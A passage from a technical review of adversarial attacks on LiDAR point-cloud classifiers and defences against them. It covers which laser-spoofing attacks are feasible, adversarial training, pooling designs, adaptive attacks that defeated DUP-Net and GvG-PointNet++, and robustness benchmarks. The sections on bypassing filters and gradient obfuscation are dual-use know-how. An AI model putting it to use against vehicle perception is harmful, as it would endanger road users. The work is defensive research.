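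Crosstalk is the better example for the objection, since it can create many false points at once. But those points lie on the sensor's beams at the wrong distances, often many metres from any surface. They resemble the random points of an HFR attack far more than a cloud in which every point has moved a few centimetres.

### Which digital attacks are feasible

| Digital attack | Feasible part | Part outside a real attacker's reach |
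|---|---|---|
| Shifting every point within ε | Small range changes from reshaping a surface | Independent sideways moves, and exact centimetre patterns made with a laser |
| Adding points beside an object | Replacing echoes on beams in the attacked sector | Extra points between beams, or points that leave everything behind them visible |
| Deleting the points with the highest saliency | Removing a sector, a covered patch or a random share of points | Picking out single points on sensors with timing randomisation or fingerprinting |

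The VLP-16 is the main exception in the last row, because a synchronised attacker can select individual beams on it. On the newer sensors, an attacker can still delete 200 carefully chosen points across an object only by editing the data digitally. The realistic threat is the removal of a whole sector, which classifier studies rarely include.

For a laser attacker, a better attack set starts from the beams. Let A be the set of beams in the attacked sector. Each of them may return a point at any distance the sensor accepts, or no point at all, and every other beam keeps its original value:

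$$S_A = \big\{X' : R_i' \in [R_{min}, R_{max}] \cup \{\text{no return}\}\ \text{for } i \in A,\quad R_i' = R_i\ \text{for } i \notin A\big\}$$

The budget is now the width of the sector and the number of beams the attacker controls within it. Distance hardly limits the attack. On a VLP-16, the attacker can choose the values of R′ to within the measured placement errors. On a sensor with timing randomisation, the values are mostly random, so training should sample them rather than optimise each one.

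Training on the usual ε-ball gives some protection against real attacks, because the ball contains every small change along the beams, and a network that withstands the whole ball also withstands those changes. The network also learns to resist sideways shifts that no spoofer can produce, which may reduce its accuracy on clean scans. A more serious problem is that the ball excludes large changes. A scan in which a car's points have moved tens of metres or vanished lies far outside an 11-centimetre ball, so robust accuracy inside the ball doesn't show that the network can handle such a scan.

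## Experiments on adversarially trained object classifiers

Adversarial training is still the most widely adopted defence for point-cloud classifiers, according to *APC* (2026), but the experiments that show most clearly how it affects a network date from 2019 to 2021. The networks classified single objects of 1,024 points, which researchers altered digitally, usually by shifting points with ε = 0.05. Many of those shifts are impossible to produce with a laser, so the results are better evidence about how networks learn than about vehicle safety.

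### Image defences applied to points

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, took attacks and defences from image recognition and tried them on PointNet and on PointNet++, a successor that groups nearby points before pooling. They mostly used 16 ModelNet40 classes with clearly different shapes, because even people confuse some of the 40, such as chairs and stools. Their adversarial training was simpler than the PGD version. For each update they took a single gradient step and averaged the losses on the clean and the attacked clouds:

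$$L_{adv} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + L\Big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2},\; y\Big)\Big]$$

The budget here, ε = 1, limits the displacement of the whole cloud, treated as one long list of coordinates. If the attack spreads this budget evenly over 1,024 points, each can move about 0.03, but it can also move a few points much further. The table shows how often PointNet misclassified objects that it had classified correctly before the attack.

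| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, limit on the whole cloud | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Ten steps, limit on the whole cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps, limit on each point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% |
| Up to ten points moved a long way | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |

Adversarial training worked well against the one-step attack used in training and reduced accuracy on clean objects by only 0.5%. It halved the errors caused by a ten-step version of the same attack. It barely helped when the perturbation was limited to 0.05 for each point separately, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the training works poorly against perturbations with a different distribution.

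Outlier removal, which deletes points that lie unusually far from their ten nearest neighbours, worked better than adversarial training against all four attacks, but those attacks were not designed to account for the filter. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) later tested a defence built around a similar filter against an attack that was, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

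PointNet's max pooling helps explain why the filter appeared so effective. A point that supplies none of the maxima has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack doesn't move it. In a one-step attack, every affected point moved exactly 0.05 and the displacement of the whole cloud averaged 1.2, so about (1.2/0.05)², or 580, of the 1,024 points moved and roughly 450 did not. Once the filter has deleted displaced points, untouched ones can supply the maxima instead. Liu and colleagues saw this as one reason point clouds are easier to defend than images.

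### How pooling affects adversarial training

The zero gradients turned out to be a handicap in adversarial training. In the 2020 study, Sun and colleagues trained PointNet with nine kinds of pooling on ModelNet40, using seven PGD steps for training and 200 for testing. If f_ij is the value of feature j for point i, and g_j is the largest of these values, the gradient of max pooling is

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_{ij}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if point } i \text{ has the largest value}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

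For each feature, the layers before pooling therefore learn from only one of the 1,024 points. Sum pooling sends the same gradient to every point, which makes training smoother, but it also gives shifted points the same weight as the rest. The table gives results for seven of the nine.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
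| Attention (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting (SoftPool) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| Sorting (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

The median result is surprising because the median is resistant to outliers. Sun and colleagues found that PGD needed many more steps to raise the loss of a network with median pooling, probably because when the attack shifts the middle value of a feature, another point soon becomes the median. The seven steps used in training then produce only weak examples, so the network never trains on anything close to the worst case. In a separate test, the median network kept 77.6% accuracy against a single gradient step, more than any other network, but only 14.5% against 200 steps with momentum. Its accuracy was still falling after 1,000 PGD steps, whereas the other networks usually levelled off by 200.

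Attention pooling learns a weight for each point and adds up the weighted features. Its flexibility over a plain sum is limited because a point gets the same weight for all its features, even if it matters for only some of them. Attention pooling's robust accuracy was close to that of sum pooling.

FSPool sorts each feature's values across all points from largest to smallest, then takes a weighted sum with learned weights. The result doesn't depend on the order of the points, and every point can contribute to every feature.

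### DeepSym step by step

DeepSym, the group's own design, replaces FSPool's single layer of weights with a small neural network. It takes the table of point features F, with one row per point and one column per feature, and processes it as follows:

1. A linear layer W recombines each point's features. The preceding layer turns negative values into zeros, typically about half of the total, and so many ties would make the sorting unstable.
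2. DeepSym sorts each column separately in descending order. The first row now contains the largest value of every feature, the second row the second largest, and so on.
3. A small network with layers of 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1 units reduces each sorted column to one number. All columns share this network, which keeps the number of weights manageable.
4. The resulting numbers, one per feature, go to PointNet's usual classification layers.

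In symbols, with the sort running down column j,

$$F' = F W^{\top},\qquad g_j = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{sort}_{\downarrow}(F'_{:,j})\big)$$

This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, one layer of weights. Four points have the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 for some feature. Max pooling returns 0.9, and a small change to any of the other three has no effect. Sorting gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and a weighted sum with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.69. All four points now receive some gradient, and a small change to the largest value changes the output by 40% of that amount instead of the full amount. Weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would reproduce max pooling, and four weights of 1 would reproduce the sum.

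Real objects return different numbers of points, but the small network needs columns of fixed length. DeepSym therefore interpolates along each sorted column and samples the required number of values. In a test with batches of eight objects, the extra layers increased PointNet's processing time from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds and doubled its memory use.

DeepSym's benefit varied with the network around the pooling layer. Compared with max pooling, it raised robust accuracy by 17.5 points in PointNet, 9.9 in DSS and 5.1 in DeepSets. In DeepSets, it was only 2.1 points better than a plain sum.

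Stronger attacks during training widened the gap. With 20 PGD steps instead of seven, PointNet reached 47.0% with DeepSym and 40.5% with SoftPool, but only 18.5% with max pooling. The extra steps raise the number of gradient computations per update from eight to about 21. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used seven steps again and did not randomly rotate the training objects. The baseline networks improved because the task was easier, but DeepSym still led by 13.6 points.

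### How much of the gain comes from the training recipe

In their 2021 study of self-supervised learning, Sun and colleagues trained PointNet with max pooling again and got far higher figures. They also tested DGCNN and PCT. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, on ModelNet40.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, default recipe | Adversarial training, adjusted recipe |
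|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.0% / 0.0% | 87.1% / 33.6% | 87.7% / 37.9% |
| DGCNN | 91.3% / 2.9% | 90.6% / 58.7% | 90.6% / 62.0% |
| PCT | 91.9% / 0.0% | 88.4% / 44.2% | 89.7% / 49.1% |

The adjusted recipe lowers the learning rate in three steps over 250 passes through the data, instead of gradually. It also removes PointNet's T-Nets, small subnetworks that compute a matrix from the cloud and multiply all the points or features by it, because an attack that changes this matrix changes everything downstream. PCT normally picks a spread-out sample of points and groups their neighbours, but the sample changes whenever the attack moves the cloud. The researchers replaced that stage with DGCNN's neighbour operation, so the PCT results in the table are for a model that is partly DGCNN.

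Most of PointNet's improvement seems to come from removing the T-Nets, which raised average robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9% over five random seeds. The runs without T-Nets had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so a difference of two or three points between single PointNet runs could easily be chance.

The larger unexplained difference is between the two studies. PointNet with max pooling had a robust accuracy of 16.1% in 2020 and 33.6% in 2021 under the default recipe, although both studies used ε = 0.05, seven training steps and 200 test steps. DeepSym also happened to reach 33.6% in 2020, so the change of recipe improved PointNet as much as the new pooling method did.

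The most likely cause of the difference is that the 2020 networks trained on randomly rotated objects, while the 2021 study used changes such as jitter and small translations. Clean accuracy was also higher in 2021, at 87.1% compared with 80.5%, as one would expect if the task was easier without random rotation. The learning rate can't explain the difference, because both runs followed PointNet's default schedule. The T-Nets can't explain it either, because the 2020 study had already removed them. The rotation explanation is still an inference, and the two papers' code and attack step sizes also differed.

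DeepSym's advantage in the 2020 study still holds, because all nine networks there were trained with the same recipe. But the 2021 comparison doesn't include DeepSym, so it is unclear how much sorting would add to a network that already reaches 37.9%. Dropping the rotations is also a doubtful way to gain accuracy for driving, because a car in a street scan can face any direction. Sun and colleagues noticed a related effect in networks that label the parts of an object. These networks were unexpectedly robust even without adversarial training, which the researchers attributed to all the objects facing the same way. A network could learn that points in the lower half of a chair are usually legs, and a shift of 0.05 would move few points out of that half.

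DGCNN's lead over PointNet is harder to attribute to the training recipe. It was 24 percentage points with the adjusted recipe and 25 with the default one, while the adjustments added only three to five. DGCNN also uses max pooling, over each point's neighbours, so max pooling alone doesn't prevent high robust accuracy.

Another reason for caution about DGCNN is that its choice of nearest neighbours has no gradient. PGD can't calculate how a shift would change which points are neighbours, so it may miss some of the worst shifts. The 2020 study had avoided such networks on the grounds that the missing gradient would make adversarial training ineffective. In 2021 the group tried several other attacks, including Auto Attack, which adjusts its own step size. DGCNN stayed ahead, but these attacks also follow gradients. A later test in *3D-ANC* (2025) used a shape-preserving attack called KNN,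 under which an adversarially trained DGCNN scored 5.5%, compared with 12.5% for an undefended one.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on ε. When Sun and colleagues tested the same networks at ε = 0.02, equivalent to about 4.5 centimetres on a car, DGCNN scored 80.9% and PointNet 63.2%. At ε = 0.06, slightly above the value used in training, they scored 48.9% and 25.1%.

### Jigsaw pre-training and local features

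The 2021 study mainly tested whether self-supervised pre-training makes adversarial training more effective. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. The most successful task was a 3D jigsaw. Sun and colleagues divided the cube around each object into 27 or 64 cells and shuffled them. The network then had to predict which cell each point originally came from.

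After 250 passes of jigsaw training, the group replaced the output layers and trained the whole network adversarially to classify objects. In some runs they also attacked the network during the jigsaw stage. The best jigsaw versions raised PointNet's robust accuracy from 37.9% to 52.1%, DGCNN's from 62.0% to 67.4% and PCT's from 49.1% to 51.3%. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

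Sun and colleagues attribute both DGCNN's lead and the success of the jigsaw to local features, which are what a network learns about small patches of surface. To put a shuffled cell back in place, the network has to recognise the patch of surface inside it. In DGCNN, a point's 20 nearest neighbours can partly correct the effect of shifting it. In PCT, a shifted point can influence the features of all the others. PointNet uses no information from a point's neighbours before its single pooling step.

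The results only partly support this explanation. If PointNet gained mainly from learning local features, pre-training on tasks that involve the overall shape should help much less. Yet PointNet reached 48.3% after learning to recognise how an object had been rotated and 50.0% after learning to compress and rebuild objects, and Sun and colleagues consider both tasks more global. Most of the 14-point gain therefore did not depend on the pre-training task. Pre-training also added 250 passes to the 250 of the final stage, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

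Local features don't protect a network that hasn't been adversarially trained. After ordinary training, DGCNN's robust accuracy was 2.9%, barely better than PointNet's. Liu and colleagues had found that PointNet++, which also groups neighbours, made errors on 92.2% of objects under their ten-step attack, compared with 74.2% for PointNet. Local structure seems to help by making adversarial training more effective.

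Learning the jigsaw and the classification jointly worked less well, lowering PCT's robust accuracy to between 40.9% and 43.1%, depending on the number of cells. Sun and colleagues think the two tasks interfere with each other because a shuffled object has very different coordinates from a whole one. An image patch keeps its colours when it moves, which may be why joint training had worked on images.

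Networks pre-trained on different tasks also had different weaknesses, so an attack on one often failed on another. Combining the class scores of three such networks raised robust accuracy to 53.5% for PointNet, 69.4% for DGCNN and 57.9% for PCT. The attacker had access to all three networks, so the gain didn't depend on keeping them secret. The method requires running three networks on every object.

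### The fall on scanned objects

All these figures come from CAD models. The same method gave much weaker results on ScanObjectNN, which contains objects scanned in real rooms. The first two numeric columns show clean and robust accuracy, in that order, without pre-training.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN | ScanObjectNN, robust accuracy with the best jigsaw pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
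| PointNet | 87.7% / 37.9% | 69.9% / 23.7% | 25.5% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% / 62.0% | 74.4% / 30.9% | 41.3% |
| PCT | 89.7% / 49.1% | 72.4% / 20.5% | 27.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by 16 to 18 points. Robust accuracy on scanned objects was 31 points lower for DGCNN and 29 lower for PCT, a loss of more than half of what each had on CAD models. PCT dropped from second place to last. The number of classes can't be the reason for the drop, since ScanObjectNN has only 15. On ModelNet10, a smaller set with ten classes of CAD models, the three networks had robust accuracies of 80 to 86%.

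Scanned objects have missing sides, noise and leftover pieces of their surroundings. If a network already classifies a half-hidden chair with low confidence, a small perturbation is enough to make it wrong. ScanObjectNN is also much smaller than ModelNet40 (2,902 objects versus 12,311), and adversarial training may need more data than ordinary training. The experiments don't separate these causes.

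DeepSym's advantage also shrank on scans. In the 2020 study, it gave PointNet a robust accuracy of 22.8% on ScanObjectNN, compared with 16.8% for max pooling, when both were trained on one-step attacks. Sun and colleagues considered these results less representative than those on ModelNet40, because even people can't recognise some of the scanned objects. That is a fair objection when comparing pooling methods, but the scans are the better guide for LiDAR, where a distant or partly hidden car is also hard to recognise. Street scans are even sparser, so there is little reason to expect better results outdoors from a classifier that handles only about three in ten attacked indoor objects.

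### Training against removed and added points

The 2021 study also trained networks against point removal and point addition, and tested each network on the attack it was trained against. The attacks removed or added 100 points on a 1,024-point object. The removal attack deleted the 14 most salient points per round in training and the five most salient in testing. The smaller rounds made the test attack stronger because it recalculated the saliency scores more often. Each added point could differ from an existing point by up to 0.05 in each coordinate.

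The results below are for ScanObjectNN. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

| Attack | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | PointNet | 69.8% → 70.9% | 48.5% → 64.2% |
| Removal | DGCNN | 79.3% → 76.2% | 60.9% → 77.1% |
| Removal | PCT | 74.2% → 73.3% | 56.1% → 73.7% |
| Addition | PointNet | 69.8% → 69.0% | 57.6% → 59.4% |
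| Addition | DGCNN | 79.3% → 77.4% | 38.0% → 63.5% |
| Addition | PCT | 74.2% → 72.1% | 39.6% → 56.8% |

Removal training raised robust accuracy by about 16 to 18 points in all three networks. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, and PointNet's rose by 1.1. With jigsaw pre-training, DGCNN reached 80.7% under removal and 81.2% on clean objects, both higher than the ordinarily trained network.

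Addition training helped DGCNN most, with a gain of 25.5 points, and PointNet hardly at all. PointNet had less to gain because it was the most resistant of the three before adversarial training. Its structure may explain this resistance, since an added point affects PointNet only if it exceeds one of the maxima. In DGCNN, an added point can also displace a real point from a list of nearest neighbours, which alters the features of points that the attack did not change.

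These scores are much higher than the 20 to 31% under point shifting, mainly because the attacks are weaker. A removal attack leaves over 90% of the original points unchanged, and an addition attack leaves all of them unchanged. A real laser attack that empties a whole sector removes far more. Later work has also used removal training against accidental damage. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a method that deletes the points a network relies on most, so that the network learns to use the rest.

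According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud*, training on a plain mixture of all the attacks can reduce clean accuracy or make the classifier overfit to one attack.

### When attacked objects score higher than clean ones

After removal training, DGCNN classified 77.1% of the attacked scans correctly and 76.2% of the clean ones. PCT was also more accurate on attacked scans, by 0.4 points. The gap was larger on ModelNet40, where DGCNN classified 93.6% of attacked objects correctly and 89.1% of clean ones.

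An attacker who may remove up to 100 points can also remove none, so accuracy under the strongest possible removal attack can't exceed clean accuracy. For DGCNN on the scans, that accuracy is therefore at most 76.2%. The removal attack tested helped the network on some objects, so it was far from the worst case for them.

Sun and colleagues say their networks fit objects with 100 missing points better than complete ones because the networks were trained only on attacked clouds. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete.

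Another possible reason is label leaking, in which an attack computed from the true label leaves a clue to that label in the altered input. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio discovered this effect in images (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). A network they trained on a one-step attack that used the true label classified up to 88.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean ones. The alterations were regular enough for the network to learn to infer the label from them. When the attack was instead computed from the class the network rated least likely, the network no longer did better on attacked images, classifying 73.4% of them correctly compared with 77.3% of clean ones at the same budget.

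The removal attack also uses the true label, since it deletes the points whose removal would most increase the loss for that label. The holes in an attacked chair may therefore follow a different pattern from those in an attacked table, and a network trained on thousands of such objects could learn these patterns. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues didn't test for label leaking.

Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with attacks of several steps, presumably because their results were more varied and harder to predict. This weakens the inference, since the removal attack also takes several steps, about seven rounds in training and 20 in testing. But it can only delete points and, unlike PGD, has no random starting position, so its results may still be fairly predictable.

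In *Defense-PointNet*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar reversal under conditions closer to those in which Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking. They trained PointNet on a one-step shifting attack that used the true label, and it classified 94.9% of attacked objects correctly but only 93.0% of clean ones. They alternated clean and attacked batches, so the network saw many complete, unaltered objects during training. Sun and colleagues' explanation of their own results therefore fits this case less well, and label leaking fits it better.

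A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for point removal. The attack would compute its saliency scores from the network's prediction for the clean object instead of the true label. If the advantage of attacked objects disappeared, label leaking would be the likely cause. If it remained, the better explanation would be that the networks had trained only on incomplete objects.

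## Robustness to attacks not used in training

The adversarially trained networks described so far were mostly tested against the attack used to train them. A high score on such a test can mislead because an attacker may use a different attack that training did not cover, or because the test attack may have missed existing weaknesses. Tests with unseen attacks can reveal the first problem, but revealing the second usually requires an adaptive attack, which is designed using knowledge of the defence to get around it.

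### Gradient obfuscation

Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defence spoils the gradient that PGD and similar attacks follow, so they no longer find the altered point clouds that would still fool the network. Deleting points, adding randomness or making the loss almost flat can each have this effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter deletes any point whose average distance to its neighbours exceeds 0.060. If an attacker moves a point so that this distance grows from 0.050 to 0.055, the filter still keeps the point, but at 0.061 it deletes it. The gradient of this keep-or-delete decision is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it, so the attacker can't use it to work out which way to move the point. An attacker can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real filter to obtain the prediction and a smooth substitute to compute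 the gradient.

Measured robustness may be overstated if accuracy levels off well above zero as the perturbation budget grows, because a very large budget should let an attacker turn any object into another. It is also suspect if a network does worse on point clouds optimised against a different network than on clouds optimised against itself. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could use those clouds too, so the direct attack must have missed some effective perturbations.

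### How an adaptive attack defeated DUP-Net

DUP-Net, a defence from 2019, cleans a cloud before PointNet classifies it:

1. A filter computes d_i, the average distance from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It keeps only points with d_i < μ + 1.1σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud.
2. An upsampling network called PU-Net fills the thinned cloud up to 2,048 points.
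3. PointNet classifies the result.

The filter should remove displaced points, and the upsampling should restore the true surface. Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error and which Xiang and colleagues had adapted to point clouds. They computed the attack against PointNet alone, then against PointNet with upsampling, and then against the whole defence. The last column gives the average straight-line displacement of the whole cloud.

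| Target of the attack | PointNet alone | With upsampling | Full DUP-Net | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampling | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The 84.5% comes from the same set-up as the DUP-Net paper's own evaluation, in which the attacker optimises against PointNet without knowing that a filter is in front of it.

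Including the upsampling network in the attack was easy because it is differentiable. For the filter, Sun and colleagues used a substitute similar to BPDA. At each step they recorded which points survived, treated that list as a fixed mask M, and computed the gradient through the surviving points only. With g for the filter, p for the upsampling and f for PointNet,

$$\nabla_X (f\circ p\circ g)(X) \;\approx\; \nabla_X (f\circ p)(X)\Big|_{X = M\cdot X},\qquad M_i = \begin{cases}1 & d_i < \mu + 1.1\sigma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

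The mask changes as the points move, but each step's gradient is accurate enough for the attack to make progress.

DUP-Net did force the attack to move points further, by about 0.05 each instead of 0.02 if the displacement is spread evenly over 1,024 points. Sun and colleagues still found the altered clouds almost indistinguishable to the eye. Plain PGD also succeeded, reducing DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with each point's movement strictly limited to ε = 0.01, or about 2 centimetres on a car. Shifts this small create few outliers for the filter to delete, and the upsampling network was sensitive to these shifts.

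### GvG-PointNet++ and its masked features

GvG-PointNet++, from 2020, tries to recognise attacked parts of an object inside the network. PointNet++ computes one feature for each local patch of points. The defence adds a "gather vector" v_i to each patch, which should point from the patch's own centre x_ci to the centre of the whole object, c_g. An attack that distorts a patch should also spoil its vector, so the network discards the feature of any patch whose vector misses by more than r = 0.08:

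$$c_i = x_{ci} + v_i,\qquad M_i = \begin{cases}1 & \lVert c_g - c_i\rVert < r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

During training, a second loss L_gather adds up these misses over all patches, and the network learns to keep it small.

The developers had tested the defence with PGD on the classification loss alone. As soon as that attack disturbs a patch enough for the network to discard it, the patch stops contributing to the gradient. Sun and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first raises the classification loss while keeping the gather vectors accurate, so that the disturbed patches stay in use:

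$$L_{adv} = L_{class} - \beta\, L_{gather}$$

A suitable β was found by binary search. The second alternative raises L_gather without regard to the classification. The network then discards so many patches that it can't recognise the object from those that remain. In this table, ε limits the change in each coordinate and δ limits the displacement of the whole cloud.

| Loss the attack raises | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | δ = 0.08 | δ = 0.16 | δ = 0.32 |
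|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Classification minus gather | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Gather only | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

The top row shows the first symptom of obfuscation. Doubling δ from 0.16 to 0.32 barely lowered accuracy, although the other two attacks did far more damage. Attacking the gather loss alone works best with a limit on each coordinate, because the attack can then disturb nearly every patch. With a limit on the whole cloud, PGD concentrates on a few important points and leaves most vectors accurate.

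### Attacks that preserve the shape

Adversarial training has no separate filter to bypass, but it covers only the changes that its attack tends to find. For example, *3D-ANC* fine-tuned a DGCNN on clean clouds and on clouds from IFGM, an attack that repeats normalised gradient steps. The fine-tuned network scored only 5.5% under the KNN attack. Under GeoA3, another attack, it scored 4.5%, compared with 4.8% for the undefended network.

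Both attacks try to keep the surface looking natural. KNN minimises a sum of three terms, shown here with the weights used in that study:

$$L_{KNN} = L_{margin}(x') + 10\,D_C(x,x') + 0.5\,D_{knn}(x')$$

The first term falls as a wrong class's score overtakes the right one's, and D_C, the Chamfer distance, measures how far the points have moved from the original surface. D_knn grows when points lie far from their nearest neighbours, so the attack avoids creating isolated points that an outlier filter would delete. The attack also limits each shift to 0.03. In *APC*, outlier removal raised DGCNN's accuracy from 4.3% to 87.8% under a plain C&W shifting attack, but only from 1.9% to 31.7% under the KNN attack.

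GeoA3 adds a term for curvature:

$$L_{GeoA3} = L_{margin}(x') + 10\,D_C(x,x') + 0.1\,D_H(x,x') + D_{curv}(x,x')$$

D_H, the Hausdorff distance, penalises the worst point. D_curv compares the surface's curvature before and after the attack. Lifting one point off a flat table top creates a small bump and raises D_curv, but sliding it along the table top doesn't.

IFGM has no such terms. It moves each point along its own gradient, so neighbouring points can go in different directions and the surface becomes rough. A network trained on these clouds may learn to ignore roughness, which would not help against a smooth change. The budgets may also differ. If the IFGM limit of 0.5 applies to the whole cloud, as in Liu and colleagues' version of the attack, then when it is spread evenly over 2,048 points, each can move only 0.011, about a third of what KNN allows.

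The 5.5% is still weaker evidence about adversarial training in general than it seems, because this DGCNN had hardly learned to resist its own training attack. It scored only 22.7% against IFGM. In *APC*, by contrast, a DGCNN trained on PGD and clean clouds scored 51.9% under KNN and 84.8% under GeoA3. But the same network scored 87.0% under the C&W shifting attack, close to its clean accuracy of 88.8%, which is suspicious because C&W has no fixed limit and can keep enlarging the change until it succeeds. The researchers probably computed the attacks against the undefended DGCNN and then tested the trained one on the altered clouds. If so, the two studies measured different things under the same attack names.

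### Hybrid training and the 2023 benchmark

An obvious remedy is to train on several attacks. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed hybrid training, which divides the objects of each class into equal parts, applies a different attack to each part and adds all the altered clouds to the training data. The mixture used three attacks: adding 200 points, removing the 300 most salient points, and PGD with ε = 0.20.

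Ji and colleagues then tested the networks on eleven attacks, eight of which were not used in training. The test attacks added 100 points, removed 200, or shifted points by up to 0.16 per coordinate, about 36 centimetres on a car. The attacker knew the type of network but not its weights, so the team computed every attack against a separate PointNet and ran the resulting point clouds through the networks being tested.

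| Attack | In the training mixture | PointNet, undefended → hybrid | DGCNN, undefended → hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 34.3% → 80.2% | 19.0% → 81.4% |
| Point removal | Yes | 59.6% → 77.6% | 73.1% → 86.1% |
| Point addition | Yes | 71.8% → 83.4% | 83.7% → 87.8% |
| SIA (slides points along the surface) | No | 31.4% → 53.1% | 51.0% → 66.3% |
| L3A (local shifts) | No | 45.4% → 50.3% | 57.3% → 61.1% |
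| AOF (smooth, large-scale changes) | No | 54.5% → 73.3% | 62.8% → 80.2% |
| KNN | No | 45.1% → 64.7% | 70.1% → 80.6% |
| GeoA3 | No | 61.3% → 75.5% | 77.4% → 82.7% |
| AdvPC (optimised to transfer) | No | 76.9% → 84.1% | 76.9% → 87.3% |
| IFGM | No | 74.6% → 85.2% | 86.9% → 88.5% |
| Perturb (C&W shifting) | No | 85.6% → 87.6% | 88.7% → 90.0% |

Hybrid training helped against every attack. Its average gain on the three training attacks was about 25 percentage points for PointNet and 27 for DGCNN, compared with 12 and 8 on the eight new attacks. Some of the new attacks left little room for improvement. Perturb, for example, hardly affected even the undefended networks. But hybrid training gained only four or five points against L3A, where there was room to improve.

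The benchmark covers eight networks, but some of its other figures look unreliable. For PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet, the hybrid-training scores under KNN and AdvPC match those of a different defence to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. A summary table also lists 76.26% for hybrid training under SIA on PointNet, but elsewhere that is the score of a larger system that combines hybrid training with outlier removal and a network that rebuilds the surface.

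That larger system raised PointNet's accuracy under the KNN attack to 85.5%. But its first two stages at inference are a filter and a reconstruction network, similar to those in DUP-Net, and the benchmark's attacks don't take them into account. Ji and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a real attacker rarely has access to a company's model. That is a fair reason to measure transfer, and most attacks did transfer poorly, but it is a weak basis for security because the protection lasts only as long as the model and the defence stay secret.

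The choice of attacks in the mixture also matters. The hybrid training in *APC* combined KNN, point removal and HiT, an attack that hides its changes in geometrically complex areas. PointNet averaged 80.1% with hybrid training and 76.1% with training on PGD alone, but DGCNN did slightly worse with the hybrid, averaging 76.7% compared with 77.6%. Under the KNN attack, DGCNN scored 52.1% with hybrid training and 51.9% with PGD training, although only the hybrid training included KNN.

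### Learned noise and adversarial rotations

*PointCAT*, by Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), generates training attacks with a second network instead of the repeated gradient steps of PGD. This network learns to produce harmful noise while the classifier learns to resist it. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of clean and altered clouds of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. Because the noise generator keeps changing, the classifier trains on more varied attacks, but only of the kinds the generator can produce.

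*ART-Point*, by Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), trains on rotations instead of shifts. It uses the gradient with respect to the rotation angles to find orientations that the classifier handles badly, then applies those rotations to other objects for variety. Ordinary training on shifted points doesn't cover rotations, because turning an object by only three degrees moves a point that is one unit from the centre by 0.052, more than the usual ε of 0.05, yet leaves the shape unchanged. Rotations around the vertical axis are also among the few digital attacks that occur naturally on a road.

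### Four defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to make features more stable in general or to repair the point cloud first. They include 3D-ANC, APC, multimodal robust prompt distillation (MRPD) and manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR). *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRPD, and *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) presented MAPR. The table gives average accuracy under attack on ModelNet40, taken from the developers' own tests.

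| Method | Attacks seen in training | Network and number of test attacks | Undefended | Adversarial training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ANC | None | DGCNN, 5 | 27.2% | 28.6% | 80.9% |
| MRPD | PGD | PointCLIP V2, 8 | 21.1% | 65.9% | 72.6% |
| APC | KNN, HiT, point removal | DGCNN, 11 | 14.6% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| MAPR | None | DGCNN, 8 | 45.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

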